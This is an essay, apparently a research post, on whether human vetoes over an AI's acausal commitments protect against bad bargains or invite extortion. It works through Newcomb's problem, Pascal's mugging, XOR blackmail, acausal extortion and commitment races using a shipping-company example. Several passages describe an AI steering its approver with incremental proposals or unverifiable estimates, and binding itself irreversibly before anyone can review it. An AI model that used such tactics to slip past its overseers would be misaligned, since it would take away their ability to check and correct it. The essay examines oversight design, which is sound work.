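# Human vetoes over an AI's acausal commitments: a safeguard against bad bargains or an opening for extortion

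## Acausal commitments, threats and the human veto

A human veto over an AI's commitments is a rule that the AI may not bind its own future conduct until a person or body, called the approver, consents. Such a rule is unremarkable for commitments that work through their effects, such as signed contracts. The hard cases are acausal commitments, which are binding policies that an AI wants because of what they imply about agents it cannot influence, or because of how such agents predict it.

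Suppose an AI system runs the payments and computer networks of a shipping company. Last month thieves copied its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and ran the copy through thousands of mock ransom demands to find out whether it pays. They have not yet sent a real demand. The AI now asks the company's finance director to approve or veto an irreversible rule against ever paying a ransom. It argues that the copy reasons as it does, so if it settles on refusal today, the copy very probably settled on refusal under test, and the thieves have probably moved on to another company. The director thinks that nothing she signs today can change what the thieves found, because they have finished their tests, and that if a demand does come, the rule will stop the company from buying its way out cheaply.

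Her caution would protect the company if the AI reasoned its way into a ruinous bargain with an imagined partner. But the thieves may be counting on that caution, since they can try to predict both her and the AI. The question is whether requiring human consent works, on balance, as a safeguard against bad bargains or as an opening for extortion. Outsiders face the AI and its approver as a joint system, and it is unsettled whose reasoning governs that system. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes two decision theories within one system, the agent's and that of the overseer who scores it.

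The case is less contrived for software than for a person. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or oracular predictors of their behaviour, whereas other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI's source code or weights. Few authors have discussed a human veto over the commitments that might result. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, comes close in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. It gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, a rule the group thinks could backfire. Most of the other arguments come from work on decision theory and on threats, which usually considers an agent acting alone, with no one to approve its decisions. Applying those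 arguments to a veto goes beyond what that work claims.

### Newcomb's problem

The director and the AI disagree about what counts as a reason to act. Philosophers have argued over much the same point since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In the problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice and left. She put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted it would take both.

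Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, given everything the act is evidence for. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, and taking two is good evidence that it is not. The expected values are:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

Wells gives the same figures in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. The evidential calculation favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is far lower than the accuracy assumed here.

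Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The choice cannot change whether the $1,000,000 is already in the box. Let *p* be the probability that it is there. Taking one box is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the prediction was, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it as the dominant option.

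An EDT agent maximises E[*U* | *D* = *d*], the expected utility given that the decision is *d*, while a CDT agent maximises E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*)]. The "do" marks an intervention, which sets the act from outside and so cuts the link between the act and whatever disposed the agent to choose it. Without that link, the act carries no information about the forecast. The finance director cuts this link when she holds the thieves' test results fixed.

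Evidentialists often point out that their agents leave Newcomb's problem richer. Wells replies on the causalists' behalf with a case in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes, who tend to take one box. They grow rich because they had better opportunities, even though they choose badly and give up $1,000 every time. Wells thinks the one-boxer in Newcomb's problem is in the same position. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, disagree because Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act she foresees. An agent can therefore get the million just by predictably taking one box, whereas nobody can decide to have blue eyes.

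A different puzzle, the smoking lesion problem, gives the director some reason to distrust arguments from evidence. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An agent following the standard form of EDT gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to protect her. An AI that reasoned this way might use a lot of its owner's resources on actions that are evidence of good outcomes but don't cause them.

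### Policies and promises

CDT and EDT agents both take account of what they have seen before they choose. An updateless policy is a rule that an agent chooses as best from an earlier standpoint and follows regardless of what it learns later. The difference shows in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor now puts in the million if she foresees that the agent will leave the $1,000 after seeing the million. Once an agent sees the million, leaving the $1,000 neither causes a gain nor gives evidence of one, so CDT and EDT agents both take both boxes. An updateless agent follows the rule that it would have been best to have before looking. If the predictor is as accurate as before, an agent whose rule is to take one box even when it sees the million will find the million there nine times in ten. The updateless agent therefore follows that rule and leaves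 the $1,000, even though it can see the money.

Such an agent maximises a quantity that has no term for observations, which MacDermott and colleagues write as the expected utility of setting the decision rule itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls this approach policy selection, where a policy is a map from observations to actions, and credits Wei Dai's 2009 updateless decision theory and, before that, David Gauthier. Updatelessness is separate from the dispute between causal and evidential reasoning. MacDermott and colleagues observe that an updateless version of CDT would also take one box here.

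Precommitment means binding oneself now to a later response so that others take it into account. Causalists don't object to it if it comes early enough to influence those others. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a CDT agent who, before the predictor makes her forecast, is offered a binding contract to take one box. The agent signs, because signing causes the predictor to fill the box. *Causal Decision Theory* similarly allows that cultivating a disposition to one-box can be rational even if one-boxing is not. According to *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, an AI that would take both boxes will modify itself to take only one if it considers in advance that it might face the problem. Signing the one-box contract after the forecast, however, would gain the causal agent nothing and cost her $1,000.

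So the finance director could, without inconsistency, approve the no-ransom rule against thieves who will copy the weights next month and reject an identically worded rule against thieves who copied them last month, because the rule's benefit is acausal only in the second case.

AIs may have better means of binding themselves than people do. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions subagents that must follow auditable instructions. It also counts a resolution to decide by updateless decision theory as a commitment, and on that reading a veto over commitments would cover changes in how an AI reasons as well as the contracts it signs. According to the Center's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, stronger commitment could spare AIs the arms races that come from a lack of enforceable agreements, but it would also make threats more feasible. It could also produce commitment races, in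 which each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have done.

### Trade without contact

The idea behind acausal trade is easiest to see in a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason identically and sit in separate rooms. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Agents who follow causal decision theory (CDT) defect because neither can affect the other's choice, so they get $1,000 each. Agents who follow evidential decision theory (EDT) treat their own choice as evidence of the other's, so they cooperate and get $1 million each.

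Acausal trade extends this to strangers who cannot interact, with each acting on its prediction of the other. The Alignment Forum's entry *Acausal trade* gives a toy example in which one agent values time and another values space. Either may find itself in a world with plenty of what the other wants but little of what it wants itself. If each would serve the other's goal in such a world, both do better on average than if each kept a surplus it could not use. Because neither can punish the other for cheating, the deal holds only if each can predict the other well enough to foresee a plan to back out at the last moment. Each must also estimate how likely it is that a suitable partner exists. The entry acknowledges that an agent with complicated goals might never be able to conclude that any specific partner has a meaningful chance of existing.

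*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) applies the argument to a universe with vast numbers of civilisations that cannot affect one another. Their inhabitants pursue different goals, so they could gain from trade, but they cannot communicate or enforce an agreement, which leaves them in a collective prisoner's dilemma. An AI persuaded by this might ask its approver for permission to spend 1% of its budget on the values of beings nobody will ever observe. An approver who reasons causally would see no return on that spending.

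### Extortion and its payoffs

Extortion is a threat to harm the target unless the target concedes, where carrying out the threat would also hurt the threatener. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. Extortion differs from trade because it leaves the target worse off than the default whether he pays or not, while trade leaves both parties better off. The default is roughly what each party would have done if simply pursuing its own ends.

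The parties often disagree about the default. *Extortion and trade negotiations* illustrates this with the Cuban missile crisis. For the Americans the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while for the Soviets it was that a country could station missiles on its allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. An approver told to resist extortion would first have to decide which demands count as extortion, and the other side will usually argue that its own demand does not.

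Dividing Alice and Bob's figures by 100 gives a small game:

| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target pays | −10 | +10 |
| Threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out | −100 | −5 |

If the target refuses and the threatener does nothing, both stay at 0. The figures come from *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, which gives three rough conditions for extortion to work well. The game meets all three. The threatener stands to gain twice what it risks losing. The target loses 10 if it gives in, but 90 more than that if it refuses and the threat is carried out. Carrying out the threat harms the target 20 times as much as it harms the threatener.

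If the victim refuses, though, the threatener loses 5 by carrying out the threat and nothing by walking away. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968, reprinting a 1959 lecture) noted that threats tend to be implausible for this reason, and that the threatener's task is to make the victim believe them anyway.

### What an approver may forbid or order

Saying that the finance director "has a veto" could mean that she can forbid a payment, forbid a binding promise, or order a payment the AI would have refused. The last power is not strictly a veto, since it compels an act instead of blocking one, but a person with final authority over a company's accounts may well have it. These powers have different effects on how often the joint system concedes.

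Suppose the director can forbid a payment. Let *A* be the set of threats the AI would give in to on its own, and *H* the set for which the director would let it pay. Payment now needs both consents, so the joint system pays only on threats in both *A* and *H*, which cannot outnumber those in *A*. The veto can therefore only remove concessions, provided the AI's own dispositions stay the same. They might not, since an AI that came to rely on the director to catch its mistakes might offer to pay more readily. Removing concessions can also increase losses, because each payment the director blocks turns a loss of 10 into a loss of 100 if the threatener follows through.

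Forbidding a promise can have the opposite effect. Suppose the AI reasons causally once it faces a demand and is sure that the threatener will follow through. It loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so it pays. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the general point that CDT agents give in to threats that are credible enough. An earlier binding promise to refuse would have prevented the payment. If the director forbids that promise, the AI will pay, and thieves who foresee this gain a reason to send the demand. The effect depends on what the AI would promise, however. Forbidding a promise to hand something over, as in an acausal trade, prevents a concession.

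The director can order payment even when there was no earlier promise to pay. If *O* is the set of threats on which she would do so, the joint system pays on every threat in *A* or *O*, which is at least as many as in *A* alone. Even if the AI has refused every mock demand the thieves put to its copy, its refusals do the company little good if the thieves expect the director to overrule it.

People would be strongly tempted to give such an order, and many philosophers would call it good sense. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, with no prospect of facing the same situation again. He thinks this person should obviously pay, because by then "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He grants that agents known to refuse are less likely to face blackmail, and he admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares, who think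 the victim should refuse, can prove their view from neutral premises.

A company could let its director forbid payments but not order them or veto the AI's commitments. The AI could then promise, without asking her, to refuse ransoms, and she could not make it break that promise. But it could also commit itself to anything else it found persuasive, including a trade with distant civilisations.

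## The case for a veto on trades with remote or improbable partners

An AI can find a trade with distant civilisations persuasive even if it thinks they almost certainly don't exist. Suppose it accepts any bargain for which

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the bargain pays off, *V* is the size of the payoff and *c* is the cost. Unless *p* is exactly zero, some value of *V* will satisfy the rule. A Pascalian trade is a bargain whose appeal rests on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. The name comes from Blaise Pascal, who argued that the chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth living as a believer.

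### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines a stranger who demands $5 and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Even 3↑↑↑3, a far smaller number, is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Under the standard formal versions of Occam's razor, a hypothesis loses probability according to the length of its shortest description, and a short description can specify a vast number. Most people would dismiss the threat and keep their $5, but Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that lacked this instinct and acted on the result of its calculation.

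Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal how likely it is that he has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes. Pascal puts the probability at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he thinks twice as many happy days are always twice as good. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in return for the wallet. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days, which is more than the one day the money is worth, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

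Pascal had resisted a smaller offer a moment earlier, when the mugger promised to return 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal replied that the chance of repayment falls as the promise grows, since he doubted that the man had so much money. This objection fails against the claim to magic, because someone who could produce any amount of happiness would be about as likely to deliver a large amount as a small one.

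CDT does not help Pascal here, because if the mugger is telling the truth, handing over the wallet will cause the happy days. A finance director who asked only what a payment would cause would have to admit that this one might cause 10¹⁸ happy days. The ordinary human habit of treating such promises as worthless protects her. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who is harder to dismiss. He wants a pint of beer, and he appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future, rather than to magic, and to the minuscule chance that an everyday act will affect that future.

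### Acausal trades of the same form

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom was writing about acausal trade, but the same sum can recommend it. For an AI that reasons evidentially, the expected gain from giving something to a distant partner is roughly

P(partner exists) × [P(partner gives | AI gives) − P(partner gives | AI does not)] × *V*

Suppose the shipping company's AI wants to spend $1 million of computing on something that a distant civilisation would value. It puts the chance that a suitable civilisation exists at one in a trillion. It estimates that its spending would make such a civilisation one percentage point more likely to give something in return, and that the gift would be as good, by the standards of the company's owners, as $10²² spent at home. The expected gain is 10⁻¹² × 0.01 × 10²² = 10⁸, or $100 million. If the director objects that one in a trillion is far too high, the AI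 can offset a lower probability by considering a richer civilisation that could give a larger gift.

The director can make a better objection by replacing the difference in brackets, which measures what the AI's act is evidence for, with the act's effect on the partner. That effect is zero, so the product is zero however large *V* is. This is much firmer protection than finding the partner improbable, because a bigger payoff can make up for a low probability but not for an effect of zero.

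It stays firm only if she is certain of her causal view or acts as though she were. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory reckless if it would give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain. They argue that people who handle uncertainty between theories of value by maximising expected utility must themselves be reckless if they give any credence to a reckless theory. An AI could make a similar argument about decision theories. If the director grants a 1% chance that evidential reasoning is right, the $100 million shrinks to $1 million, which only covers the cost, but making *V* 100 times larger restores the case for paying. So the veto works better if she treats "no effect, no payment" as a rule for approving commitments than as one hypothesis among several.

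### XOR blackmail

Defenders of EDT reply to the smoking lesion problem that a smoker who notices her own craving already has evidence of the lesion, so lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, prefer an example to which this reply does not apply.

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1 million of damage. An accurate predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do on receiving a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000. It says that the predictor has sent it only because exactly one of two things is true: either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. (XOR is the logician's abbreviation for "exactly one of the two".) If the predictor makes no mistakes, there are four possibilities:

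| Homeowner's disposition | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay on getting the letter | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Would refuse on getting the letter | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

If the letter arrives, an EDT agent reasons that if she pays, there are no termites and she loses only $1,000, whereas if she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1 million. Paying is much better news, so she pays. A CDT agent treats the state of the house as fixed. If *q* is her probability that it has termites, she expects to lose *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 by paying and *q* × $1,000,000 by refusing, so refusing is $1,000 better whatever *q* is.

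Across a whole town, homeowners who follow the evidential reasoning do worse on average, even though it sounds sensible with the letter in hand. If one house in ten has termites, those who would pay lose an average of $100,900 each (0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000), while those who would refuse lose $100,000. Both groups have termites equally often. As Soares and Levinstein put it, paying affects only when the letter is sent. *Termite dilemma*, an online entry on the same case, points out that the predictor could make a business of finding sound houses that belong to EDT agents and writing to all of them. People who would refuse get a letter only if they have termites, so for them it is a free warning.

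If the letter concerned one of the company's warehouses, an AI that reasons evidentially would ask the director to approve the $1,000. She could stop the payment by asking what it would cause. The company would have $1,000 less and the warehouse would have as many termites as before, so she would do better to veto the payment and send an inspector. If the predictor forecasts what the AI and director do together, her veto also makes the company one that refuses to pay, so the predictor has no reason to write when the warehouse is sound. But this depends on her asking the question, and a nervous director might be tempted to pay, as Soares and Levinstein expect some of their readers to be.

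The example counts against EDT but not against acausal reasoning in general. Soares and Levinstein favour functional decision theory, in which an agent considers what would follow if her decision procedure gave a different output. Such an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, as an EDT agent does, but refuses to pay here because no output of her procedure would remove the termites. An updateless agent would also refuse, since a policy of paying has an expected loss of $100,900 and a policy of refusing has one of $100,000. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the philosopher David Lewis that EDT recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news". They add that Lewis's example, Newcomb's problem, doesn't show this, because some rival theories also recommend taking one box. If an AI followed one of those rivals, the director's veto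 would be redundant in the termite case.

Yudkowsky objects in *Termite dilemma* to calling the case blackmail. It isn't extortion in the usual sense, because the predictor doesn't threaten to put termites in the house. When a threatener would do the damage himself, paying may well cause him to hold off, and the director's question then becomes an argument for paying.

### Extortion by agents nobody can contact

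An AI that believes in acausal trade may also come to believe in acausal extortion, in which an agent threatens to harm a target it cannot communicate with, expecting the target to work out the threat. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it.

Anyone who accepts acausal trade has already accepted much of the case for worrying about acausal extortion. Both depend on agents predicting one another, and it would be odd if prediction could support offers but not threats. The extorter doesn't have to reach its target, because it could run simulated copies with the same experiences and harm those. If there were 999 copies and one original, a target unable to tell which she was might put the probability of being a copy at 99.9%. Causal decision theory (CDT) gives less protection here than it does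 against distant trading partners, because a copy that refuses causes its own punishment. A causal reasoner who took the scenario seriously would therefore have a reason to comply. The argument is still Pascalian, because the believer can imagine enough copies to outweigh the extorter's improbability.

The most common reply is that we cannot tell what such extorters would demand. One future AI might punish people who failed to help it, while its rival might punish those who did. A third might punish anyone who gives in to threats. Some people conclude that the threats cancel out. Yudkowsky considered a similar answer to Pascal's wager, that for every god who rewards belief another might reward disbelief. He thought it easy to argue that infinite rewards cancel, but in a finite mugging the probabilities have to cancel *exactly*, or the tiny difference left over will determine the choice. Believers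 in the basilisk also deny that the threats are balanced, because they think an AI that wants to exist is more likely than one that wants the opposite.

The same ignorance supports a better argument, which doesn't depend on an exact balance. A threat is useful to an extorter only if it changes what the target does, and a target who cannot work out the demand cannot comply with it. An extorter who understands this has no reason to make the threat. Even if the demand were obvious, the extorter would gain only from compliance. Punishment would use up resources, so the extorter would do best to be feared without punishing anyone. Carrying out the punishment makes sense only if the target can tell which extorters would really punish, and no human can model a superintelligence that well.

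People who remain worried argue that the extorter might be an alien of roughly human intelligence with a powerful AI at its command, and that such an alien would be easier to model than a superintelligence. That may be true, but nobody knows what aliens want either. A second argument is that conflicting demands make matters worse, because the target will be punished whatever she does. If so, no decision would help, and the director would have no reason to approve a concession to anyone.

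These replies depend on how little humans know about possible extorters, and a very capable AI might know more. If it could simulate a distant agent in detail, it might discover both the demand and whether the agent would follow through. A veto would then restore some of the protection. To profit from the joint system, the extorter would have to foresee the director approving a concession to someone she has never heard from, based on an argument she may not be able to follow. An approver's inability to keep up with the AI is usually a weakness, but here it makes the company a less attractive target. This suggests that acausal extortion would usually waste the extorter's resources, though it doesn't rule out an extorter who punishes regardless of what it stands to gain.

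### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The director turns Pascal's mugger away because she treats one chance in 10 quadrillion as zero. Ignoring tiny chances is surprisingly hard to defend as a general rule. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, her chance of getting any extra life is below one in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

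Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such gambles has an unattractive feature. Under a reckless theory, one should take the last ticket over the first if the prize is large enough. Under a timid theory, one should sometimes refuse a slightly lower chance of a better prize, no matter how much better it is. The only way to avoid both is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

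A simple cut-off does not solve the director's problem. If she ignored any chance below one in a million, she would still approve the first 13,808 swaps and end up with a ticket that has barely more than one chance in a million of working. An AI could lead her to the same result honestly, by submitting a long series of proposals that each look like a small improvement on the last. To avoid this, she would need to compare each proposal with the company's starting position.

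Timidity has stranger consequences. A timid theory might hold that a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large, is no better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. But one could get from the 10% gamble to the 9.9% gamble in 1,000 steps. Each step looks like a clear improvement, because it multiplies by ten the lives saved in the 9.9% case and gives up only one life in the remaining 0.1% case.

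Timid theories can also make local choices depend on distant events. If there is an upper limit to how good the world can be, then the value of lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty depends on how close the world already is to that limit, which depends in turn on what happened long ago in other galaxies. This is awkward for a director who vetoed a trade because distant civilisations were not the company's concern.

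Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, uses drawbacks like these to defend fanaticism, which is nearly the same as recklessness. He argues that people who avoid it must turn down attractive trade-offs and let their rankings depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. Often they must also fail to rank gambles the way they know they would if they learned more. He finds fanaticism more plausible than these consequences. His *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the argument from remote events against objections from the philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

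The philosopher Bradley Monton takes the other side and recommends ignoring outcomes below some threshold of probability. He calls this Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in a letter of 1714. Beckstead and Thomas think the common form of the view fails because its results depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years can also be described as many tiny chances of slightly different decades, and a rule that ignored each of them would make the offer worthless. Monton can break some ties by preferring an option that is better however things turn out, but Beckstead and Thomas reply that this does not help when an option is better in almost every case. As a repair, they suggest discounting the extreme ends of the range of outcomes instead of individual outcomes, although they think the result is still implausibly timid. *A dilemma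 for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) raises the related problem that in some lotteries every outcome is improbable and none should be ignored. The view therefore needs a way to pick out the problem cases, and one kind of procedure for doing this brings fanaticism back.

A more practical reason for ignoring Pascal's mugger is that expected value is a good guide to bets one can repeat until the results average out, and nobody can repeat this one often enough. An AI that accepted Pascal's deal a million times a day for a century would pay about 36.5 billion times. If the chances were independent, it would have about one chance in 270,000 of ever collecting.

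*An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, offers the director a further defence. It distinguishes low objective chances, such as those of a fair lottery, from low credences that reflect uncertainty about what the world is like. A one-in-a-trillion estimate that some civilisation exists and would reciprocate is of the second kind, so the director could round it down to zero and still take a known one-in-a-trillion risk of disaster seriously. Any threshold she picks would be somewhat arbitrary, though, and Rethink Priorities acknowledges that rounding down will sometimes lead people to ignore possibilities that matter.

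The paradoxes seem to be a serious problem for Monton's view as a theory of value, but less of one for the veto. The director refuses the acausal trade because the payment has no effect on the partner, so she needs to discount small probabilities only when a mugger promises real effects. If she didn't discount them even then, the AI would be reckless with the company's money. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite one. An AI that followed such a theory could be talked out of the company's money by whoever told it the most extravagant story.

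### Sound bargains and the AI's own estimates

A flat refusal to trade without causal contact can also lose money when the partner is neither improbable nor strange. Two firms might run copies of the same AI, and the copies might face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. If one firm's director vetoed cooperation because it could not affect the other copy, her company would probably get $1,000 instead of $1 million.

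Some trades with distant civilisations may not be Pascalian either. Suppose a million civilisations exist, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of reasoning enough like the AI for its choice to be evidence about theirs. The AI should then expect about 1,000 of them to match it, and the chance that none do is far below one in 10⁴⁰⁰. The trade would still depend on a small probability if the civilisations either all matched the AI or all failed to, as they would if the main doubt were whether acausal influence makes sense at all. So the director cannot dismiss every such proposal as a Pascal's mugging, and she can refuse some of them only by rejecting the AI's decision theory.

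Soares and Levinstein discuss a smaller purchase that a strict causalist would refuse. In a story from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Death tells a traveller that he will come for her tomorrow. He has already chosen between Damascus and Aleppo, based on a perfect prediction of where she will go, and she will die if they are in the same city. For $1 she can buy a truly random coin, which Death cannot predict, to choose for her. Without the coin she is certain to die. With it she has an even chance of surviving, which is worth $499 after the price of the coin if she values her life at $1,000. Yet on leading versions of CDT she shouldn't buy it, because, holding Death's location fixed, she always expects at least one of the cities to give her an even chance or better for free, which is worth at least $500. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even committed causalists would turn the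 coin down. If they are right, everyday judgment is not quite the same as CDT, and a sensible director might approve some purchases that the theory forbids.

The protection her judgment gives also depends on where she gets her information. Bostrom's mugger asks for Pascal's probability before he names the payoff, then picks a payoff large enough to make the trade look worthwhile. Pascal checks the sum and says, "I admit I see no flaw in your mathematics." A director who takes *p* and *V* from the AI and checks the multiplication is in much the same position. If the AI's estimate of the chance that a distant civilisation will reciprocate is a million times too high, her approval will rest on the same error. She can't easily get a second opinion, because another copy of the AI would probably make the same mistake and no human has relevant data.

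The director can avoid much of this by asking what a payment would cause, because the answer does not depend on how many civilisations exist or how they reason. But she may still need the AI to tell her which events are causally connected. In the ransom case, the AI told her the thieves had finished testing the copy. If it had said they were still running tests, the rule against paying would have looked to her like an ordinary deterrent, and she might well have approved it.

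## The case for a veto on early updateless commitments

The shipping company's AI now asks to become updateless, which would fix all its policies, not just a rule about ransoms, by what it believes today. It asks for the director's answer tonight because rival AIs may be about to do the same. The danger is that the AI will bind itself permanently while it still has very little information about the agents it will have to deal with. This request doesn't depend on distant civilisations or tiny probabilities.

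### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, explains why an AI might be in such a hurry. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats when conceding has better consequences than refusing. Concern for their reputation can stop them from giving in, but not if the stakes are high enough or too few future bullies will hear about it.

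Between two such agents, the one that binds itself first has a large advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve or crash. Similarly, in extortion, the threatener gains by being first to commit to carrying out the threat, and the victim gains by being first to commit to refusing.

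An agent moves first if the other learns of its commitment before choosing its own commitment, regardless of which came earlier in time. In acausal bargaining, agents can observe one another's thoughts, so nobody can bluff, and Kokotajlo thinks there is constant pressure to commit before thinking further.

Becoming updateless is attractive in such a race because it is like making many commitments at once. When an agent adopts an updateless policy, it settles how it will respond to every threat and offer it will ever receive, so any mistake in its beliefs at the time can affect all those responses.

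The worst outcomes occur when agents commit in ignorance of each other, as when both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the two AIs meet years later, they go to war.

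Two AIs could disagree in good faith about what division is fair. Suppose they have 90 units of computing power to divide. The first AI could use all of it, but the second could use only 45. The Nash solution gives them 45 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI 60 and the second 30, because each then gets two-thirds of its maximum. If the first AI has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second to Nash, they claim 105 units between them, and each regards the other's claim as bullying. If they had committed to the opposite principles, their claims would have totaled only 75 and would not have conflicted.

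Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, and that some AIs would be harder to retaliate against than any human. He adds that people do fight this way too, especially under anarchy. He also considers the objection that an AI could surely see the disaster coming, and answers that the incentive to commit early would push it to commit before it had thought enough to see it.

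Kokotajlo's own experience suggests an argument for a veto, though he doesn't discuss one. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. "I am now glad that I couldn't actually commit to anything then," he writes. He could change his mind because people are bad at binding themselves. An AI that can rewrite its own code lacks this protection unless someone else has to approve its commitments. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but a veto on irreversible commitments could be worth having even if the chance is only moderate.

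### When an updateless agent concedes

An updateless agent refuses to give in to a threat only if refusing looks best from its prior, meaning the beliefs it used to choose its policy.

In the extortion game described earlier, paying costs the target 10 and a threat carried out costs it 100. Suppose a share *f* of threateners are unconditional, so they make and carry out threats whatever the target's policy is. The rest can predict the target and threaten only those who would pay. For each threatener it encounters, the target expects to lose:

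- 10 if its policy is to pay, because both kinds of threatener make demands
- 100*f* if its policy is to refuse, because only the unconditional ones do

An updateless agent therefore binds itself to pay if its prior puts *f* above 0.10.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, find the same threshold in a game of Chicken between Alice and an opponent who can predict her perfectly. A normal opponent swerves if he foresees that she never will, but a "crazy" one drives straight regardless. Alice loses 10 in a crash and 1 if she swerves. If *p* is the probability that her opponent is crazy, never swerving has an expected loss of 10*p*. Swerving whenever he drives straight loses 1, because both kinds of opponent will then drive straight. She therefore does better to swerve if *p* is above 1/10.

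The threshold makes the agent's prior very important. Suppose the company's AI starts out believing that 20% of threateners are unconditional. It expects to lose an average of 20 per threatener by refusing, so it commits to paying 10 instead. If the true share is 2%, it loses 10 to every threatener when refusing would have lost it an average of 2. An AI that believed the share was 2% when it was really 20% would make the opposite mistake. It would commit to refusing and lose an average of 20 per threatener instead of 10.

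The AI could reduce this risk by adopting a policy that depends on what it learns. Suppose it thinks the share is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.38, which again averages 0.2. If it could find out which is true before choosing, it would refuse in the first case and pay in the second, for an average loss of 6 instead of 10. But threateners would then have a reason to fake the evidence. A thief who would normally walk away after a refusal could carry out one threat, at a cost of 5, to convince the company that he was unconditional. The first payment of 10 would more than cover that cost. An AI that foresees this may decide it is safer to commit now and ignore later evidence.

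Suppose the director vetoes the promise to pay and tells the AI to study the problem first. The company will probably pay any demands it receives in the meantime, as the AI wanted to promise, so the delay costs almost nothing. But if the AI wanted to promise to refuse, and was right that only 2% of threateners are unconditional, each threatener it encounters during the delay costs the company 10 instead of 2. Vetoing a promise to pay is therefore much cheaper than vetoing a promise to refuse.

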